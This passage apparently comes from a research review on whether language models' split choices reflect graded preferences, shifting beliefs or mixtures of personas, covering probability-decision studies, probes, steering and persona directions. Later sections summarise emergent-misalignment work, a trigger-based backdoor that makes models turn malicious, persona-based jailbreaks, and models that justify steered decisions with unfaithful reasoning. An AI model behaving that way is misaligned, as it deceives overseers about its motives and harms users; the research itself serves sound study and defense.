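A researcher can also leave the facts out of the prompt, ask the model how likely they are, and see whether its estimate predicts its choice. The estimate and the choice need to come from the same run, because an average across runs can hide why the choices split. Suppose one model always puts the chance that the nets are better at 70%, while another puts it at 95% in 70% of runs and at 12% in the rest. Both average about 70%, but if each model picks the option it thinks is probably better, the first always picks the nets and the second picks them in only 70% of runs.

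The researcher should ask for the probability and the choice in separate copies of the conversation that share the same reasoning, so that the model can't adjust its choice to match the probability it just gave.

In an earlier medical study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' stated probabilities account for their decisions. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They sampled 200 cases per task, with five repetitions, and asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

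Suppose a model gives each of two patients a 40% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than others with the same stated probability, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin and colleagues found this pattern in all 16 combinations of model and task.

The decision usually added little information beyond the stated probability. They predicted who was actually ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. The 95% interval for the reduction was above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

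Yamin and colleagues take such a result to mean that a model has information that it does not report. Beliefs that vary between runs could also explain it. If a model reports 40% in one conversation and acts on 60% in another, its decision provides a second estimate, and two estimates together often predict better than one. Taking the report and the decision from the same reasoning would show how much of the gap this variation explains.

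They also checked whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. The results for the other six were inconclusive. Stated probabilities therefore seem to be a useful but incomplete guide to what these models act on, at least in medicine.

Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment measured how much beliefs vary between runs. It covered 30 cases in each of three domains, with five pieces of reasoning per case and five probability reports after each piece. For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, differences in reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities stated for the same case. A model's probability reports generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same reasoning.

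The charity explanation works only if this variation is large enough to change the model's choice. If one piece of reasoning led to a stated probability of 65% and another to 75%, the reasoning could account for most of the variance in stated probability without ever changing which charity the model picked. Researchers should therefore report how often the stated probability crosses the point at which the choice ought to change.

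### Changing the stakes

That point depends on the stakes. If *p* is the probability that the nets are better, a model that maximises expected lives saved picks them when

*p* × (extra lives if the nets are better) > (1 − *p*) × (extra lives if the wells are better).

A model with a settled belief of 70% in the nets should switch to the wells once their stakes are more than 2.3 times as high. If the belief varies between runs, raising the stakes on the wells shows how sure the model was in each run. The model that is 95% sure of the nets in 70% of runs should keep its 70–30 split until the stakes on the wells are 19 times as high, and then always pick the wells.

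Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes in this way for decisions such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They told the model that a missed case was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In a second version, acting was a bet that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. In a third, they told the model to act if the probability of illness was above 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%. A model that maximises its expected score should make the same decisions in all three versions.

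They then estimated the probability at which each model acted half the time. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet.

A model might therefore give an event a 60% chance and still refuse a 2-to-1 bet that would gain 0.8 points on average. Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite their work as reporting inconsistency. But a refusal could also reflect risk aversion, as Smolin and Wilder point out, or a dislike of gambling. Comparing several versions of the same decision helps separate these motives from doubt about the event.

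The prompts in this experiment supplied the values, so the results show how well models can act on a belief under someone else's priorities, but not what the models would prefer if the prompts didn't specify them.

### Lotteries with stated and unstated probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries to test whether their fitted utilities behave like those in decision theory, where a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by probability. If a kayak has a utility of 1, a horse 0 and a bicycle −1, an even chance of a kayak or a bicycle should have the same utility as a horse.

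In a standard lottery, the prompt states the probabilities, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". The utility of each lottery was fitted from the model's choices and compared with the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in larger models.

Because the prompt fixes the probabilities, doubt about them should play little part in these results. The results also give some support to the graded reading, because the test depends on how much better one prize is than another. If the horse were almost as good as the kayak, it should easily beat the lottery, even though the three prizes would be ranked the same.

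A mixture of characters could pass the same test. If each character values a lottery at the weighted average of its prizes' utilities, the average utilities across characters follow the same rule. Suppose one character gives the kayak 3 and the bicycle −1, and an equally common character gives both −1. They value an even lottery between the two prizes at 1 and −1, which averages 0. This is halfway between the average utilities of the kayak (1) and the bicycle (−1).

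In implicit lotteries, the model must supply the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the probability-weighted average utility of individual candidates winning. The gap was again smaller in more capable models, and its size had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They conclude that larger models take the underlying events into account and don't just plug stated numbers into a formula.

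This test mixes beliefs with values. A large gap could mean that the model's values are inconsistent, or that its probabilities for the candidates differ from those in the calculation. A small gap is weak evidence if the candidates have similar utilities. If every likely Democrat scores between 0.9 and 1.1, the average falls in that range whatever the probabilities are. A model could then pass by treating all mentions of Democrats alike. A stronger test would use outcomes with very different utilities and ask the model separately how likely each one is.

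### Vague options

Doubt can also come from how an option is described. Mazeika and colleagues tell the model that the two options "describe observations about the state of the world" and ask which "implied state" it would prefer. The model therefore has to infer what each observation implies before comparing the two. One outcome is "You receive ownership of a popular domain name", and such a domain could be worth a fortune or almost nothing.

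Suppose a model assumes in 70% of reasoning runs that a domain name would sell for $100,000, and in the rest that it would sell for $100. If it chooses only by monetary value, it will choose the name over any sum between those prices, such as $1,000 or $50,000, in 70% of runs. A Thurstonian fit would give the name a large variance, which looks like an erratic or lukewarm valuation, even though the model valued the name firmly in every run. If the two assumptions were equally common, the choices would split evenly and look like indifference.

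A split that stays flat across a wide range of sums counts against a single chooser with graded preferences, as with the growing bonuses on the horse. But characters who firmly disagree about what a domain name is worth would also produce a flat split. Stating the resale price should remove the split if it came from vagueness about the name's worth, but some of it should remain if the characters differ in how much they would enjoy owning the name.

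Any scenario a researcher describes is bound to be incomplete, as Weber notes in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, a response to another paper by Manski. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions come closer to complete than most because they state each option's expected return and risk. In a question about a kayak, the researcher could state whether the recipient lives near water, whether they already have a kayak and how much it would sell for, and then check which of these details changes the split.

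### Characters who disagree about facts

Characters can make opposite choices even if they want the same things. Another of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes is that the United States introduces a national carbon tax to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose one character believes the tax would cut emissions at little cost, and another believes it would destroy jobs and leave emissions unchanged. Both want clean air and full employment, but the first favors the tax and the second opposes it. Utilities fitted to their choices would make this disagreement about facts look like a difference in values.

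This affects how to interpret experiments with assigned personas. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play American politicians and fitted utilities to each one's choices. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. The low correlation probably reflects some difference in values, but the simulated Sanders and Trump may also have expected different consequences from the same event.

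Beliefs alone can produce several rankings, since Chawla and colleagues found more than one component even when models compared city populations. To measure how much of a political difference comes from beliefs, a researcher could ask each persona how the carbon tax would affect emissions and jobs, then have both choose between stated outcomes without mentioning the tax. If they still choose differently between "emissions fall by 10% and 50,000 people lose their jobs" and "nothing changes", they probably weigh emissions and jobs differently. Even then, they might disagree about how much harm a 10% fall in emissions would prevent.

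## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can record the numbers an open-weight model computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes. Experiments of this kind have found a graded scale of value inside one model, and several characters the model plays seem to share it. The experiments have not yet explained why a model given the same prompt chooses a kayak in 70% of runs and a horse in the other 30%.

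### Probes and steering

A network keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes, and every layer updates the list. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts something of interest:

prediction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

The *x*s are the activations. The researcher chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit some examples, then tests the prediction on others. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

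Steering tests whether changing the activations changes behavior. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the researcher pushes the activations along it while the network runs. If pushing the activations along a "likes this task" direction makes the model choose the task more often, the direction can influence the choice.

### A preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition math problems and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. Then they showed each model one task at a time and trained a probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the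 end of the user's message.

On tasks left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left out a whole topic, such as math or fiction, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on a separate text-embedding model, which mainly encodes what a task is about, did worse.

With a correlation of 0.87, the probe's errors are still about half as large as the spread of the utilities, though some of that error is noise in the fitted utilities. The probe can easily separate a task Gemma usually chooses from one it usually rejects, but it may be a poor guide when Gemma's choices between two tasks split 70–30.

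To steer Gemma, the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. Over 150 pairs, this moved the average chance of choosing the first task between about 1% and about 99%, depending on the sign of the steering. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Intermediate averages don't show that any single choice changed gradually, because each pair could have flipped abruptly at its own threshold. Steering a single 70–30 pair in small steps would settle whether its choice changes gradually or abruptly.

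Steering barely worked on Qwen, although the probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma. In a test with ten pairs, steering at the usual strength moved the choice rate by at most 6 percentage points. The causal evidence therefore comes from one model.

Gemma also doesn't rely on this direction alone. When the researchers removed it from the activations, Gemma's choices stayed the same on 98% to 99% of pairs. They suggest that the computation is spread over many other directions. But they counted only which task won most of three runs, and that measure can miss a large change in the strength of a preference. If every preference weakened from 99–1 to 93–7, the winner would stay the same on almost 99% of pairs, even though the log-odds would fall by 2, more than twice the kayak's lead over the horse.

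### One scale, several characters

The researchers then gave the models personas, including an evil one, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions, supplied a reply that carried out each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. In Gemma, the probe scored the harmful conversations 4.5 points lower than the harmless ones with no persona, but 1.2 points higher under the evil persona. The text-embedding probe still scored the harmless versions higher, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

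This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. The gap shrank towards zero without changing sign in Gemma at the end of the user's message and in Qwen at both points.

A probe trained on the default assistant also partly predicted other characters' utilities. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have done no better than −0.15. But its predictions from the evil persona's activations correlated at +0.24 with that persona's own utilities, which is only about 6% of the variance. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe's correlation with the tested character's utilities was higher than the correlation between the two characters' utilities.

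Steering transferred better. Pushing along the assistant's direction moved the average choice rate of the six other personas from about 5% to 95%. The researchers could also push the evil persona into choosing helpful tasks. This suggests that the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because a positive push should then have sent the evil persona towards harmful tasks.

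The sharing does not always extend to characters trained into a model's weights. When the researchers trained a sadist into Qwen's weights, the assistant's probe was useless for it (correlation −0.10). But in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into its weights. The failure with the sadist is probably less relevant to an ordinary 70–30 split, because any characters behind that split would run on the same weights.

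### How both readings can be right

These results are evidence of a graded internal quantity that affects Gemma's choices and depends on the active character. Graded preference and persona mixture can then both be true, because persona mixture describes which character is choosing and graded preference describes how that character chooses.

The two equally common characters pick the kayak over the horse 90% and 50% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of 2.2 and 0. Both have graded preferences and use the same internal scale, but their combined rate of 70% gives log-odds of 0.85, which is neither character's preference.

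A successful probe can't rule out a mixture within a single computation either. A network could represent one character's values along one direction and another character's along a second, then choose by a 70–30 weighted average of the two. That average is itself a weighted sum of activations, so a probe would find it, and steering along it would change the choice.

To look for further directions, Gilg and colleagues removed the first one from Gemma's activations and trained new probes. These could still predict utilities on familiar topics but failed on unfamiliar ones. A single general scale could explain this result, but so could a mixture of characters. In the simplest version of the mixture, where the two characters' values are unrelated and vary equally, removing 0.7 × first character + 0.3 × second character leaves 0.3 × first character − 0.7 × second character. This remainder has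 no correlation with the model's overall utilities, so a new probe would also fail on unfamiliar topics.

The study also leaves open whether a model alternates between characters when no prompt asks it to play one. The researchers wrote the tastes they were testing into the persona prompts. The mathematician's prompt, for example, described a character that would always rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose. The researchers did not take a choice that split 70–30 without a persona prompt and sort its individual runs by character.

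### Predicting which way a run will go

Sorting the runs would require measuring the character in each one before it answers. A researcher could ask the kayak question 500 times with an identical prompt, let the model reason, and record the activations at several points before the text mentions either option. The researcher could then measure how strongly each run's activations express various personas and check whether that predicts its choice.

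Researchers usually measure a persona by comparing a model's activations when a trait is present with those when it is absent. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for instance, averages the activations over altruistic replies from Qwen 2.5-7B and subtracts the average over non-altruistic ones. The persona directions should be built from questions other than the kayak one, because a probe trained directly on the kayak runs might only detect that the text is moving towards the subject of rivers.

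Accuracy is a poor score here, because guessing "kayak" every time is right in 70% of runs. A better score is the chance that a randomly chosen kayak run has a higher persona reading than a randomly chosen horse run. Guessing scores 0.5, and the score should also stay near 0.5 if every run has the same graded chooser. A perfect reading of two firm characters would score 1, but for the characters who choose the kayak 90% and 50% of the time, even a perfect reading would score only 0.74.

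A high score wouldn't show that the character caused the choice. Assuming that the recipient lives in the countryside, for example, could make the reasoning sound more adventurous and also favor the kayak. To test for causation, the researcher could hold the persona reading constant during the reasoning and sample again. If the split came from two characters with firm preferences who differ along that direction, it should become much more lopsided. If it stays at 70–30, differences along that direction probably don't explain it.

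*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sets a minimum for how strongly a model's activations express the default assistant, and raises them whenever they fall below it. This cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get around a model's safeguards) by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the paper's capability tests.

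### Why one-letter answers can't be sorted

The test fails when the model answers a fixed prompt with a single letter, because all 500 runs repeat the same computation up to that letter. The persona readings are therefore identical in the kayak runs and the horse runs, so the score is exactly 0.5 even if the network contains two characters with opposite tastes.

Gilg and colleagues found that much of Gemma's choice is in place before it writes anything. They took two prompts with the same tasks in opposite orders and copied the activations at the end of one message into the other. When they copied the activations at all layers, the chosen task flipped in 57% of cases. But these activations are the same every time the prompt is repeated, so they can explain why the split is 70–30 instead of 50–50 but not why a particular run chose one task over the other.

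When a model reasons before choosing, its activations differ between runs only because the sampled text differs. Anyone with the full text and the network could recalculate them, so they add no information to the text. They are still useful in practice because the network may respond to signs of character that the text classifier described earlier misses.

### What studies of persona directions have measured

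No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used persona directions to predict individual answers to a repeated preference question. The closest work varies the prompt, the model or the training.

Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a main direction that separates assistant-like roles from theatrical ones. In longer conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell along this direction. Because the researchers didn't repeat the same conversation many times, their results don't establish that the remaining variance comes from chance differences between runs.

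They also measured the direction in one reply and harmful behavior in the next, so the reading came before the behavior it was used to predict. Across 2,750 opening turns, the reading correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then answered harmful questions. But the opening turns told the model to play different roles, and an instruction to play a demon, for example, could affect both the reading and the later answers.

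In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function. Their method is a good template for studying the timing. The probes already scored above 0.9 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale before the first reasoning token. The score dropped early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly perfect by the end.

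The early success came from comparing requests that had a suitable tool with requests that didn't. For repeated runs of one request, the score would have to start at 0.5 and rise as the texts diverged. When it rose would show when the choice became predictable. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models towards the opposite decision and found that the reasoning often justified the new decision. A model's stated reason for choosing the horse is therefore weak evidence of what caused the choice.

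Several studies examine emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a way to distinguish misaligned models from ordinary ones by their average activations on a single prompt. This method identifies which model is answering, but a 70–30 split occurs among the answers of a single model.

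Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, come closest to comparing samples. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt from one fine-tuned model, one aligned and one misaligned, and calculated the average difference in activations over 50 prompts. They acknowledge that this difference may reflect the answers' content, because they averaged over the answers' tokens. To predict a run's outcome, they would have needed to measure activations before the answers diverged in content.

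Their other experiment shows how a fixed internal state can set the proportions of a split. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced the outputs of five small components with those of the same components in the original model. In the model trained on risky financial advice, the share of misaligned answers to nine prompts fell from 51% to 13%. The experiment did not show what distinguished the runs that still produced misaligned answers.

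In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer each item on a moral questionnaire ten times under each of 100 personas. Training on insecure code made the repeated answers much less stable. But the model gave its rating first, so the ten repeats started from the same internal state. A change of character between runs therefore can't explain the instability. Costa and Vicente recorded activations only once per persona, at the end of the prompt.

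*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) measures individual reasoning runs, but for correctness. A probe on averaged activations classified pieces of math reasoning as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy. The test covered many different problems, so the probe may have relied partly on problem difficulty.

If the per-run test found nothing on the kayak question, the persona directions might have missed the relevant character. Testing them on a model with known characters would help to check this. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn malicious when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. A researcher could adapt this by training a model to open its reasoning with one word 70% of the time and another word 30% of the time, and to continue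 as a kayaker after one and a rider after the other. If persona readings taken later in the reasoning couldn't separate the kayaker runs from the rider runs, a null result on an ordinary model would mean very little.
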